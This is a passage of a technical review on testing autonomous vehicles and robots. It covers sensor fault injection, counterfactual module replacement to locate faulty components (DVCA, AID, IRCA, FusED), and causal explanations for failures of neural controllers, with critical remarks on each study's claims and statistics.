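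The team also compared the genetic algorithm with randomly chosen settings, giving both methods the same number of trials. The random method found fewer violations, but it still found every type of lidar fault that could cause one. Testers who only want to know which types of lidar fault are dangerous may not need the genetic algorithm.

### Do the injected faults resemble real ones?

A paired comparison can show that an injected fault caused a crash even if no real sensor would behave that way. To judge realism, testers need to know whether the injected signal looks like the real one, whether its severity is plausible, and how often the fault occurs on the road.

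A harsher fault model would cause more violations whether or not cameras fail that badly. Tian and colleagues compared FADE with an existing benchmark of image and lidar corruptions, using the same scenarios and search. FADE's overexposed images caused 28.1 violations, compared with 9.6 for the benchmark's brightened ones. The researchers present this as an advantage, but it isn't evidence that FADE's faults are realistic. They acknowledge that the permitted range of each setting may affect how hard violations are to find, and leave a study of those ranges to later work.

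Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, take the real faults as their starting point. They reviewed the literature on cameras, lidar and radar and sorted the faults by origin:

- hardware, such as a dead pixel or a weakening laser
- environment, such as fog, glare or radar echoes from a wall
- calibration, such as a sensor that vibration has shifted
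- software inside the sensor, such as a driver that crashes or delivers frames in the wrong order
- combinations in which faults make each other worse, such as a worn lidar scanner in fog

They call fog and glare faults even though the sensor is working properly. The evidence in the review is also uneven. Most camera studies concern weather, and there is so little research on radar hardware that a main source for its faults is a study of an airborne radar.

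Their open-source toolkit turns the list into 94 injection routines (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar), each with four levels of severity. The toolkit can inject a fault over consecutive frames and repeat the same schedule later. It labels every frame with the fault's category, its severity and the part of the sensor affected. These labels are useful for training programs to detect sensor faults.

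The routines reproduce the symptoms of a fault, not the physical process behind it. Possenti and colleagues apply them to recordings from Boreas, a public driving dataset, and show the resulting images, but they run no driving tests. The car in a recording cannot react to the corrupted image, so these examples cannot show whether a fault leads to a crash. A tester would have to connect the routines to a simulator to find out.

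Nascimento and colleagues inject errors after perception, so they do not need realistic sensor faults. The same missing vehicle could result from a damaged lens, a badly trained network or an overloaded processor, so one test covers all three. A missing vehicle multiplied the odds of a crash by 5.2, a blind region by 4.9 and a phantom vehicle by 2.2. The reports of real incidents that the researchers cite do not include miles driven, so they do not show how often such errors occur on the road.

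The results also depend heavily on the scene. Rotating the perceived positions by 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a crash by 7.2, while none of the leftward rotations had a significant effect. At a junction with traffic from the other side, leftward rotations might well be more dangerous than rightward ones. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a crash, while a delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, but the length of delay that becomes dangerous presumably depends on the speed of the traffic.

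### Checking that the fault took effect

*EAST* (Yuhao Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies fault injection to robot arms controlled by trained neural networks. (A different Tian, Haoxiang, led the FADE team.) The tests run in digital twins, which are detailed simulations of the physical robot and its surroundings.

EAST can introduce a fault in eight ways. It can hide the target object from the camera, delete the object's name from the instruction, or swap the roles of two objects. It can move an object or change its friction. It can also override a command to the gripper, delay one arm, or make one arm let go before the other has hold of the object. Before scheduling a test, the software checks that it makes sense. For example, an early release only applies to tasks in which one arm hands an object to the other.

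The team fixes the tests, their order and their random seeds in advance, so earlier results cannot influence which tests come later. It also runs each task without a fault for comparison. During each test, EAST records whether the fault took effect, for example by logging the altered command. Nascimento and colleagues' runs lacked this information, and most of the lasting errors never appeared in them.

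The experiment combined six tasks, two types of control network and eight kinds of fault. Of the 96 combinations, 74 passed the checks. EAST tried all 74 in each of five repetitions and obtained valid evidence for 63. It put the robots in challenging situations about as often as a simple rule or a random choice among valid tests did. Its advantage is that it covers the combinations systematically.

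In 82 valid runs, the robot completed its task but broke a safety rule. In one of them, an arm released an object before the other arm was ready. A tester who recorded only success or failure would have missed all 82. The tester still needs to compare each run with the fault-free run before blaming the injected fault, because the robot may break the same rule without it.

### From the simulator to a real car

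Nascimento and colleagues' study and EAST's experiments took place entirely in simulation. CARE's developers repeated their check on a physical robot, but they varied its settings and did not inject sensor faults. FADE's developers did reproduce sensor faults on a real vehicle running Apollo. They chose five faults that had often caused violations in simulation. For each, they picked ten simulated violations, tried to reproduce them on the car, and repeated the whole procedure five times:

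| Fault | How the team produced it | Violations reproduced, average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens partly covered | Sheets of paper | 60% | 50–70% |
| Dirt on the lens | Coloured confetti | 62% | 50–70% |
| Lidar moved | Different mounting position | 80% | 70–90% |
| Lidar tilted | Adjustment by hand | 82% | 70–90% |
| Strong light on both sensors | Powerful torch | 92% | 80–100% |

Overall, about three quarters of the simulated violations also occurred on the real car, and lidar faults reproduced them more reliably than camera faults did. Tian and colleagues conclude that the effects are "reliable and deterministic" in the real world, but that is too strong for the two camera faults, where about four in ten violations did not recur.

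The physical tests also lack the control that makes FADE's simulations convincing, because the team reports no fault-free drives of the real car. For safety, the team used cardboard boxes in place of vehicles and pedestrians. A network trained on real traffic may fail to recognise a box as a vehicle even through a clean lens, so some of the physical violations might have occurred without the fault. A fault-free drive past the same boxes would have shown whether they did.

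The team also tested the real car only in cases that had produced a violation in simulation. The results therefore show how often simulated violations also happen on the real car, but not how often runs that were safe in simulation are also safe on the road. For example, mist on the lens caused a violation in about one in 500 simulated scenarios, but the team did not drive the real car with a misted lens to check whether violations are as rare.

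## After a failure, how do testers find the module responsible?

Testers know where a fault is when they inject it, but after an ordinary crash they have to find the module that went wrong, and several modules often look wrong at once. In the first fatal collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian, Uber's software detected the victim, a woman pushing a bicycle, 5.2 seconds before impact but classified her as a stationary vehicle. Each time the software changed her classification, it erased the record of her movement. The prediction module therefore did not project her path into the car's lane, and the planner chose a route that would have avoided only a stationary object.

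*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) uses this crash to show why reading the logs is not enough. The logs show that the prediction was wrong, but not whether the prediction module was defective or had only received bad data. Testers can find out through counterfactual replacement, which sets a variable to a good value rather than the bad value used in fault injection. They replace one module's output with the correct output, rerun the scenario and check whether the failure disappears.

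### Replacing one module's output at a time

Wan and colleagues built driving violation cause analysis (DVCA), a tool for Apollo 7.0. It gets most of the correct module outputs from the simulator, which holds every object's true position and the path the scenario assigns to each road user. To replace the control module, the simulator moves the car exactly along the planned path.

The order of the replacements matters, because replacing a module's output with a correct one also removes the effects of errors in every earlier module. In the Uber crash, correct predictions might have saved the pedestrian even if the prediction module had no defect of its own. DVCA tries perception before prediction, so it would identify perception as the responsible module in such a case.

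DVCA then looks for the last moment when correct output from that module would still have prevented the crash. It replaces the output from the middle of the run onwards, checks the result and keeps halving the interval. Because the car is never in exactly the same place at the same time in a rerun, DVCA matches outputs by the car's position, speed and acceleration instead of by time.

Nobody can supply a planner's correct output, because no known algorithm guarantees the best path in the time available. DVCA therefore replaces the outputs of all the other modules with correct ones, and if the car still breaks a rule, it attributes the failure to the planner. This would be wrong if a pedestrian stepped out so late that no planner could have avoided the collision.

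DVCA identified the right module for all eight real bugs in the test. But seven of the eight were in the planner, so a tool that always returned the planner would have scored almost as well. The tests with injected errors are better evidence, because they covered five modules and DVCA identified the right one every time.

### Testing suspects in groups

Replacing dozens of suspect modules one by one takes too long. *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (Fariha, Nath and Meliou, 2020) addresses this problem for ordinary software that fails only occasionally on the same input. Its method, AID, first searches logs of successful and failed runs for events that occur in every failed run and in no successful one. It then orders these events by time, since a cause cannot come after its effect.

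AID then uses a fault injection tool to repair several events at once. For example, the tool can delay one thread of the program so that it no longer collides with another, or force a function to return the value it returns in successful runs. If the program still fails, AID rules out the whole group. If the failure stops, AID divides the group and tests the parts.

In the worked example, 11 events precede the failure, and the true causal chain runs from P1 through P2 and P11 to the failure. AID first repairs P4, P5 and P6 together. The program still fails, so this one intervention rules out all three, and a second rules out another branch. Repairing P1, P2 and P3 together stops the failure, and two more interventions identify P1 as the root cause.

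AID needs three more interventions to find the path from P1 to the failure. Repairing P2 or P11 stops the failure, so both are on that path. When AID repairs P3, P10 disappears too but the program still fails, which rules out both. AID uses eight interventions in total instead of 11.

Fariha and colleagues tried AID on six real programs. One was a PostgreSQL database driver that sometimes crashed when opening a connection. The logs contained 14 possible causes, and AID used five interventions to trace the crash to two threads using the same array index at once. Parts of three other programs, all from Microsoft, had been failing for months without the developers finding the exact cause. The developers confirmed AID's explanations.

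AID needed 89 interventions across the six programs. Group testing that ignores the order of events would have needed up to 176 in the worst case. Because AID's figure is an actual count, the typical saving may be smaller than this comparison suggests.

AID makes only repairs that leave the rest of the program consistent. If a function that looks up an average salary fails, AID can safely force it to return the right number. But if a function that updates a salary fails, forcing it to return "OK" leaves the old salary in the database, and the program may fail later for a new reason. AID relies on developers to mark which functions are safe to override.

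AID also assumes that each failure has a single root cause, which always leads to the failure through the same sequence of events. It can treat two events that must happen together as one combined event, but it cannot handle a failure that either of two separate causes could produce on its own.

### IRCA: finding more than one faulty module

*Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents IRCA, a method that allows for several faulty modules. IRCA examines the perception system of Autoware, an open-source driving system. The perception system has ten modules in its fullest configuration. A neural network called CenterPoint detects objects in the lidar data, a second lidar module groups nearby laser points into clusters, and a network called YOLO detects objects in the camera images. Other modules check and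 merge the results, and a tracker follows the objects from frame to frame.

Wang and colleagues call a wrong module output a fault and a wrong final list of objects a failure, although for the car as a whole both are errors. IRCA compares each module's output with the real objects around the car and looks for four "fault modes":

- missing obstacle: the module leaves out a real object
- ghost obstacle: the module reports an object that does not exist
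- misclassification: the module gives an object the wrong class
- parameter error: the object's position, size, speed or rotation is wrong by more than a set threshold

IRCA records errors as four digits; for example, 0011 means a misclassification and a parameter error. IRCA treats every module with a wrong output as a possible cause of the failure and connects these modules in a graph that follows the software's design, as DriveFI's graph does.

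Many suspect modules have only passed on an error from an earlier one, so IRCA narrows the graph in two stages. The first stage, branch pruning, works at fusion points, where several branches meet. IRCA picks the branch that has the fewest earlier modules and replaces its output. If the fused result becomes correct, IRCA keeps that branch and drops the others, because repairing one branch is enough. If the result stays wrong, IRCA drops that branch and treats the fusion module as a suspect. The second stage repeatedly halves the remaining chain.

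In Wang and colleagues' example there are seven modules, P1 to P7, and two fusion points, C1 and C2. P1 and P2 meet at C1, which leads through P5 to C2. The other branch into C2 runs from P3 to P4. After C2, the data pass through P6 and P7 to the final output. The search goes as follows:

1. IRCA replaces P1's output. C1 stays wrong, so IRCA drops P1.
2. It replaces P4's output. C2 becomes correct, so IRCA drops P5 and everything that leads to it.
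3. The chain P3 → P4 → P6 → P7 remains. IRCA replaces the outputs of P3 and P4 together, but the final output is still wrong. P6 is now receiving correct data, so there must be a fault in P6 or P7.
4. IRCA replaces P3's output alone and checks the output of P4 instead of the final output. It is now correct, so P3 is faulty and P4 only passed on its error.
5. IRCA tests P6 and P7 separately and finds that P7 is faulty.

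The modules responsible are P3 and P7. AID would have missed P3. The final output stayed wrong in step 3, so AID would have ruled out both modules it had repaired. IRCA avoids this by checking the output at the end of the first half of the chain, where a later fault cannot hide the result.

A similar case occurred in Apollo, which failed to report pedestrians that were visible in the camera image. Correcting the camera network's output did not help, because the fusion module was discarding it. IRCA identified both modules.

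### How well IRCA works

The first dataset came from problems that developers had reported to the Autoware Foundation. Wang and colleagues reproduced nine groups of problems but left out two because the cause was in the planner. In the other seven, the car failed to detect objects such as large buses, traffic cones or cyclists close to a car. For the second dataset, the team injected errors into module outputs. Six groups had one error and six had two, with 100 failure scenarios in each group.

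The team compared IRCA with AID, DVCA and Root Cause Discovery (RCD), a method developed for cloud computing. RCD normally learns a causal graph from data, but here it received the same graph as IRCA. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines precision (the share of blamed modules that are really faulty) and recall (the share of faulty modules that the method finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

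| Method | Real faults | One injected error | Two injected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRCA | 95.39% | 96.73% | 88.59% |
| AID | 74.99% | 94.21% | 63.56% |
| DVCA | 67.16% | 91.17% | 57.34% |
| RCD | 47.23% | 87.13% | 59.63% |

IRCA's average recall was 97.50% with one injected error and 89.83% with two. With two errors, AID's recall was 47.67% and DVCA's was 43%. DVCA stops searching once it has found one cause, while AID continues but wrongly clears modules when more than one is faulty. Most of IRCA's advantage therefore comes from finding the second fault. (Wang and colleagues put its lead over AID in F1 at 12.97%, but their own results give a difference of 25 percentage points.)

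The tests with one error were fairly easy. In four of the six groups, the error was in the tracker, the last module, so no later module could pass it on and become another suspect. IRCA averaged 0.96 interventions per scenario in the one-error tests. For the real faults, it averaged 2.99 interventions and took 4.67 minutes.

The 95.39% also depends on how IRCA is scored. A developer can often restore the missing object by repairing any one of several branches, and IRCA's answer is scored against the correct branch it matches best. That is reasonable for a developer who wants one repair that works. If the faulty modules on all the branches are counted instead, IRCA's F1 for the camera and lidar system falls from 97.47% to 78.32%. The lower figure is more suitable for a developer who wants a complete list of defects.

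Wang and colleagues also drove a real car running Autoware around a small community. Autoware failed to detect a pedestrian standing next to a parked car 13 metres ahead and, in another scene, a traffic cone 10 metres ahead. IRCA traced the missed pedestrian to the clustering module. It traced the missed cone to two branches, one of which contained CenterPoint and the module that validates obstacles.

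In both cases the object appeared once the team replaced the outputs. This only weakly confirms the diagnosis, because the replacement already contained the missing object. It shows that the later modules pass on a correct detection, but not that a repaired clustering module would have detected the pedestrian. Both failures also resembled known Autoware problems, which adds some support.

In Apollo 9.0, IRCA found all the faulty modules in ten scenarios, six with real faults and four with injected ones. The team did not run the other methods on these scenarios.

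### Faults that combine, and outputs that nobody could produce

IRCA excludes "collaborative" faults, which cause a failure only in combination. Wang and colleagues say that they found none in Autoware. Their own data suggest otherwise, at least for faults on different branches. For the missed cones, repairing any one of three branches would have been enough, so the system missed a cone only when all three went wrong:

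cone missed = (CenterPoint OR validation wrong)
AND (clustering OR association wrong)
AND (YOLO OR camera fusion wrong)

IRCA handles this kind of combination by finding one branch to repair, but it can miss a defect when the combination is within a single branch. Suppose two modules in a row each shift a pedestrian's position by 0.4 metres, and the car can tolerate an error of 0.5. Replacing the first module's output reduces the total error to 0.4, so the failure disappears, IRCA rules out the second module, and the developer repairs only the first.

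Multiple faults are probably common, since only one of the seven groups of real faults involved a single faulty module. Wan and colleagues justify their single-fault assumption by noting that Waymo's cars drove up to 18,000 miles between disengagements, so two independent faults in the same mile should be extremely rare. But faults can share a cause, and systems with redundant sensors mask many single errors, so the remaining failures will involve combinations of faults more often than this calculation implies.

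Replacement also needs a correct output to insert. The simulator provides one in tests, but on a real road somebody has to establish what was there. Even when the correct output is known, the module may have been unable to produce it from its input. Autoware missed some cones because too few laser points had hit them, and perhaps no detector could have recognised a cone from those points. IRCA would still identify the detector as responsible, although the best repair might be to use a better lidar.

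A replacement that makes no difference can also be informative. In one simulated scenario, Autoware stopped at the foot of a ramp, as if the slope were an obstacle. IRCA ruled out object recognition as the cause. The team then found that the planner was also reading the unfiltered laser points, which bypassed the object recognition modules. Autoware's developers confirmed the problem.

Testers cannot find which part of a neural network is at fault by replacing a module's whole output. For a software agent built on a language model, they may also not know what the correct output of a step would be.

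### Swapping the fusion method

To find which collisions resulted from the way openpilot combines camera and radar data, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, replace the method of combining the data instead of an output. By default, openpilot reports nothing ahead unless the camera's confidence exceeds 50%, even if the radar has detected something. The exception is when the car is moving slowly close to another vehicle.

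In one simulated crash, a cyclist cut in front of the car, 2.9 metres ahead. The radar put the distance at 3.9 metres and the camera at 11.8 metres, with low confidence. The fusion rule reported no vehicle ahead, and the car accelerated into the cyclist.

The tool FusED searches for collisions in which one sensor was right but the fused result was wrong. It then reruns each collision with an ideal fusion rule, which picks the sensor reading closest to the truth. If the collision disappears, FusED attributes it to the original fusion method. It found more than 150 such cases.

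The ideal rule uses the truth only to choose between the two readings, so it never reports an object that both sensors missed. It therefore tests the software more fairly than inserting a perfect output would. The test can still miss some fusion errors, because a rule that combined the two readings might prevent a crash that the better reading alone would not.

The comparison works only if nothing else changes between the runs. Zhong and colleagues made the communication between openpilot and the simulator synchronous, then reran 100 collisions and 100 safe runs with the original settings, and all 200 ended as before. Probably fewer than about 1.5% of reruns would end differently by chance, so chance variation in the simulator can explain only a few of the collisions that disappeared.

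Zhong and colleagues conclude that their test never wrongly attributes a collision to the fusion method. The test does show that the collision depended on the fusion method, but an accurate and confident camera reading would also have saved the cyclist, so the camera's error was just as necessary for the crash. Replacing modules shows which repairs would have prevented the crash, but developers still have to decide which module should have handled the situation and which is cheapest to improve.

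The team also wrote a better fusion rule, which gives the radar more weight and keeps track of vehicles moving towards the car's lane. It prevented about three quarters of the collisions they tried it on. They tried it only on scenarios where the old rules had failed, so the test does not show whether the new rule causes crashes in other scenarios.

### Diagnosing a fault while the robot is running

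A robot far from its engineers has no simulator to supply the correct output. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that instead predicts what the robot's perception system would produce under each of several possible faults. The robot then compares these predictions with what it observes.

Comparing whole images would be difficult, so the method uses a few simple measurements, which Han and colleagues call reliability tests. Examples are the number of recognisable points in the image, the sharpness of the image and the number of pixels that stay the same when the camera moves. The engineers simulate each fault beforehand to learn how likely each test result is. After every new observation, the robot updates the probability of each fault with Bayes' rule:

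new probability of fault i ∝ old probability × P(test results | do(movement), do(fault i))

Some faults look alike from where the robot happens to be, but moving may separate them. Suppose a spacecraft's camera finds few recognisable points, and the cause is either a broken lens or dark ground, each equally likely at first. The numbers are invented:

| | Chance of few points with a broken lens | Chance of few points with dark ground | Probability of a broken lens after finding few points |
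|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the camera still | 80% | 70% | 53% |
| Turn towards bright ground | 80% | 10% | 89% |

To score a movement, the method adds up how much the predicted test results for each fault differ from those of a healthy system and from those of every other fault. It measures each difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. In this example, the divergence between the lens and dark-ground predictions is 0.03 if the camera stays still and 1.36 if it turns. The method gives more weight to more likely faults and subtracts a penalty for straying too far from the planned path. A search program then looks for the movements with the highest score.

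Han and colleagues tested this on a simulated spacecraft near an asteroid, with three possible faults: unwanted rotation of the camera, a broken lens and a region with too little visible detail. Every method, including simple fixed thresholds, identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds. Only the version that chose its own movements identified mild ones. Random movements did worse, so the benefit came from choosing informative movements and not from movement alone. The team gives no success rates over repeated trials, so the method's reliability is unclear.

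The predictions also depend on the spacecraft's estimate of its own position and orientation, which in this simulation came from the same camera that might be faulty. A bad enough fault could therefore distort the predictions meant to reveal it. The method assumes that only one fault is present and that it is on the list. If the lens broke while the spacecraft was passing over dark ground, the test results might match neither prediction well, but the method would still select whichever single fault fitted best.

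## Which behaviours of a learned component are to blame?

Replacing a module's output can show that a neural network is responsible for a failure, but the developer has no faulty line of code to correct. The weights that produce a bad decision also produce good ones in other situations. Diagnosis is even harder for an end-to-end driving model, a single network that turns camera images into driving commands. It has few internal boundaries where a tester could inject an error or insert a correct value.

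Researchers have therefore looked for causes in a network's inputs and outputs. They try to identify the outputs that led to a failure, or the objects in the scene that led the network to produce those outputs. This doesn't require access to the network's weights, which suppliers often keep secret.

### Treating a network as a table

*Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2023) treats a learned component as a table that gives an output for every input. The method looks for a set of entries that is an actual cause, in the Halpern-Pearl sense, of the failure, and for new values for those entries that would have prevented the failure.

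Inputs such as speed are continuous, so the method divides them into cells and assigns each cell one output. It shrinks the cells until the resulting table is close to the network's behaviour and leads to the same failure.

A hypothetical controller receives only the distance to a stopped van. It can leave the brakes off, brake gently (3 m/s²) or brake hard (6 m/s²). The car is 60 metres from the van and travelling at 20 m/s, so the square of its speed is 400. Over 20 metres, gentle braking lowers this value by 120 and hard braking by 240.

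| Distance to the van | Original output | Random table that works | Repaired table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 m | None | Hard | Gentle |
| 40 to 20 m | Gentle | Hard | Gentle |
| 20 to 0 m | Hard | Gentle | Hard |
| Available reduction in speed squared | 360 | 600 | 480 |

The original controller removes only 360 of the 400, so the car hits the van at about 6 metres a second.

The causal model has true-or-false variables for each row, such as "the output is at least gentle" and "the output is at least hard". Together they determine the outcome, which the simulator computes. Changing "none" to "gentle" flips one variable, while changing it to "hard" flips two, so searching for a minimal set of flips favours small changes in behaviour. With only one variable per row, both changes would count equally.

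The search begins by trying random tables until one prevents the failure. It then moves each entry back towards its original value, one step at a time, and keeps a step only if the car still stops. Starting with the row nearest the van, it can restore "hard" in the last row and "gentle" in the middle one. It can also reduce the first row from "hard" to "gentle", but restoring "none" would cause the crash again. The search therefore identifies the lack of braking between 60 and 40 metres as the cause of the crash, and gentle braking there as a repair for the controller.

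Another possible repair is to brake hard in the middle row and leave the others unchanged. The result also depends on the order of the search. Starting with the row farthest from the van would have led to gentle braking in the first row and hard braking in the middle one, although either change alone is enough to stop the car. A second pass would remove the unnecessary change, but the published pseudocode makes only one pass.

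### The mountain car experiment

Lu and colleagues tested the method on the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Controlled by their neural network, the car started at rest in the valley and failed to reach the goal within 110 time steps.

The table had 252 input cells, each a combination of position and speed, and 20 possible outputs. Random sampling found three tables that reached the goal. The team moved each one back towards the original controller, and all three still reached the goal. One of these repairs changed 153 of the 252 entries. Moving back one step at a time took 1,231 simulations and about two and a half hours. A binary search, which tries larger steps, took 880 simulations and 83 minutes.

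Blaming 153 of 252 entries does not narrow the problem down much, and the set is larger than it needs to be. A successful run makes at most 109 decisions and so uses at most 109 entries. At least 44 of the changed entries had no effect on the repaired run and could have kept their original values. Lu and colleagues offer a proof that their method returns a minimal cause and write that it avoids blaming "innocent" behaviours, but this result contradicts both claims.

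If random sampling finds no table that works, the method reports that the component alone probably did not cause the failure. After 3,838 unsuccessful samples, it gives 95% confidence that at most one table in a thousand would work. But working tables can exist and be much rarer than that. If success requires 20 particular entries to be in the correct half of the output range, only about one random table in a million will qualify. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the set of possible tables is so large that even a tiny fraction of it can contain many working ones.

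They also acknowledge that they repaired the controller for one starting condition and that it may fail from others. The braking example has the same problem. To stop from 25 metres a second, the car must reduce the square of its speed by 625, but the repaired table can reduce it by only 480. An actual cause explains one run, so preventing that failure does not show that the repair works in other scenes or that it keeps previously safe runs safe.

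Testing this for the mountain car with 300 runs from other starting points would have taken less than 40 minutes, because each simulation took less than eight seconds. If all 300 runs succeeded, the team could be 95% confident that the repaired controller fails from fewer than 1% of such starting points. The team should include starting points from which the original network succeeded, because changing 153 entries could easily make the controller fail from them.

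### Searching recorded runs for a bad decision

Causal repair needs a simulator that can rerun the failure with different outputs. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, look for causes in a collection of recorded runs instead. A decision counts as a cause of the failure if the collection meets three conditions:

- In at least one run, the decision occurs and the failure follows.
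- In at least one other run, neither occurs.
- In every run that matches the failed one in the relevant variables and contains the decision, the failure follows.

Checking every combination of runs soon becomes too slow, so the method uses two simplified versions of the data. One is a small sample of the runs, which is enough if it contains an example for each of the first two conditions. If it doesn't, the method adds more runs.

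The other version merges similar states, which shrinks the data but can create sequences of events that never occurred. If the third condition holds even with these extra sequences, it also holds for the real runs. If an extra sequence violates the condition, the method removes that sequence and checks again. Any cause it finds meets all three conditions in the full data, but the search may never finish.

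The simplified versions saved a lot of time in tests on a simulated lunar lander, for which the researchers trained more than 570 neural networks. With them, the method handled 80,000 runs in under 250 seconds. Without them, a standard logic solver reached the 20-minute limit at 20,000 runs, and a faster data search reached it at 55,000. A larger first sample also reduced the refinement needed for 1,000 mountain car runs, from 28 rounds when the data search started with 1% of the runs to two when it started with 10%.

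In one lunar lander example, two landers had drifted equally far to the left of the landing pad. One fired its main engine and missed the pad, while the other fired its left engine, moved right and landed. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour conclude that firing the main engine was the actual cause of the failure. However, the two landers had different controllers, so the second may have landed because its controller made better decisions afterwards. To isolate the effect of the engine choice, a tester would have to change it in the failed run and let the original controller make the remaining decisions.

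The method also does not require a cause to be minimal, and it can use only alternatives that some recorded controller tried. It is therefore better for finding suspicious decisions in a large log than for proving that one of them caused the failure.

### Which obstacles led to the crash?

A developer may learn more from the situation that led to a bad decision than from the decision itself. Elimelech and colleagues look for the smallest set of obstacles that still makes a simulated car crash in the same way when all the others are absent. A neural network steers the car and controls its acceleration using laser scans of the track.

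An explanation must reproduce the same crash, which here means the car hits the same obstacle. In one example, the car still crashed after the team removed an obstacle, but at a different place, so the remaining obstacles did not explain the original crash. An explanation also cannot include obstacles the car had not yet detected when it crashed.

An exhaustive search tries every combination of the detected obstacles, and each additional obstacle doubles the number of combinations. The team's faster method first removes random groups of obstacles and records which removals change the crash. It then gives each obstacle a degree of responsibility:

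responsibility = 1 / (size of the smallest group that includes the obstacle and whose removal changes the crash)

An obstacle's responsibility score is 1 if removing it alone changes the crash, and 1/2 if one other obstacle must also be removed. The method puts obstacles back on an empty track in order of responsibility until the original crash recurs, then looks for a smaller set among those obstacles.

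Elimelech and colleagues tested this on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table shows the median number of simulations, including the 100 or 200 used to estimate responsibility:

| Obstacles on the track | Exhaustive search | Guided search, 100 samples | Guided search, 200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 137 | 237 |
| 9 | 192 | 177 | 342 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 |

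The guided search always found an explanation of the smallest possible size, typically two or three obstacles. It is worthwhile only on crowded tracks, and with 15 obstacles on the track it saved time only at 200 samples or more. Without the final step, it needed only 109 simulations for 15 obstacles, but the typical explanation had nine or ten obstacles instead of three.

### Moving obstacles instead of removing them

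Members of the same group extended the method to continuous inputs. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, move obstacles by varying distances and give more responsibility to those that need to move less:

responsibility = 1 / (1 + d)

Here d is the size of the smallest change found that involves the obstacle and prevents the original crash.

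In their example, removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 prevents the crash, so all five score 1 under the old definition. Obstacles 7, 8 and 9 are enough to cause the crash on an otherwise empty track. Under the new definition, these three score 0.55, 0.90 and 0.66, while obstacles 0 and 5 score 0.36 and 0.38. A search that follows the new ranking therefore tries obstacles 7, 8 and 9 before 0 and 5.

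The team tested both rankings on 1,500 crashes in two simulators, LiteRacer and MetaDrive, with 10 to 14 obstacles. The new ranking consistently led to an explanation in fewer simulations. The team also measured how early each ranking covers all the possible explanations of a crash, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new ranking scored higher in 74 of 75 settings and tied in the other.

The old ranking may have been a weak baseline. In LiteRacer it scored between 0.08 and 0.23 on this measure, while a random order would score about 0.25 if every explanation contained three obstacles. This may be because responsibility measures the effect of removing obstacles from a full track, while the search looks for obstacles that cause a crash on an otherwise empty track.

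### Reproducing a crash and preventing it

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech et al., 2026) separates these two questions. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track. A necessary explanation is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the full track prevents the crash.

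In their example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are sufficient for this crash, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 does not prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are still present, but removing both 1 and 3 does. Those two obstacles are therefore a necessary explanation, although they cannot cause the crash by themselves.

Yaacov and colleagues describe a sufficient set as one that causes a failure "even if all other elements are changed or removed", and suggest using it to generate more failures. Their formal definition is weaker, because it only requires the set to cause a failure on an otherwise empty track. For example, obstacles 7, 8 and 9 are sufficient for a crash, yet removing obstacle 0 from the full track prevents the crash even though all three are still there. Presumably the other obstacles steer the car onto a safer path. Testers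 who use a sufficient set to create new failures therefore have to simulate each new scene.

A necessary explanation requires only that the car no longer fails in the same way, so a crash into a different obstacle would count as prevention. It also describes a change to the scene rather than to the network. Developers cannot move obstacles on a real road, but they can use the result to decide which situations to add to the training data.

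The team again tested 1,500 crashes, now with 15 to 19 obstacles. The search could not remove the obstacle that the car hit, because that would be a trivial answer. In every setting, the responsibility-guided search for a necessary explanation took fewer simulations than an exhaustive search. The reduction ranged from 5% to 78% and was usually smaller in MetaDrive.

The team then used necessary explanations to find a similar scene without the original crash. Their method used a third of its 400 simulations to find explanations and the rest to move only the obstacles in those explanations. They compared it with random changes and with DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from safe and failed runs to predict which nearby scenes are safe.

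In LiteRacer, the new method and random changes always found a scene that avoided the crash, while DeCaF sometimes failed. In MetaDrive no method always succeeded, but the new one did so most often. Its main advantage was that it changed the scene less. The table gives the average distance from the original scene with 19 obstacles, for crashes where all three methods succeeded:

| Track | Necessary explanations | DeCaF | Random changes |
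|---|---|---|---|
| LiteRacer, short and narrow with repeated bends | 0.42 | 0.67 | 1.03 |
| MetaDrive, curve | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| MetaDrive, straight | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| MetaDrive, mixed | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

DeCaF was closer in only one of the 75 settings. It also took longer, for example 15 minutes instead of 8 on the LiteRacer track in the table. A harder test would compare DeCaF with random changes to just one or two obstacles at a time. Changing fewer obstacles keeps a scene closer to the original even if they are the wrong ones, so this comparison would show how much the causal explanation adds.

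### Does attention identify the objects that matter?

Many driving networks produce attention weights, which look like an explanation of the car's behaviour. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, uses these weights to control how much information from each part of the input goes into each part of the output. Developers often treat an object with a high attention weight as one that influenced the car.

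Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested this on PlanT 2.0, a transformer that plans a car's speed and path from a list of nearby objects. They took more than 80,000 scenes from the CARLA simulator, removed one object at a time, and measured how much the plan changed. Their score for an object is the larger of two ratios:

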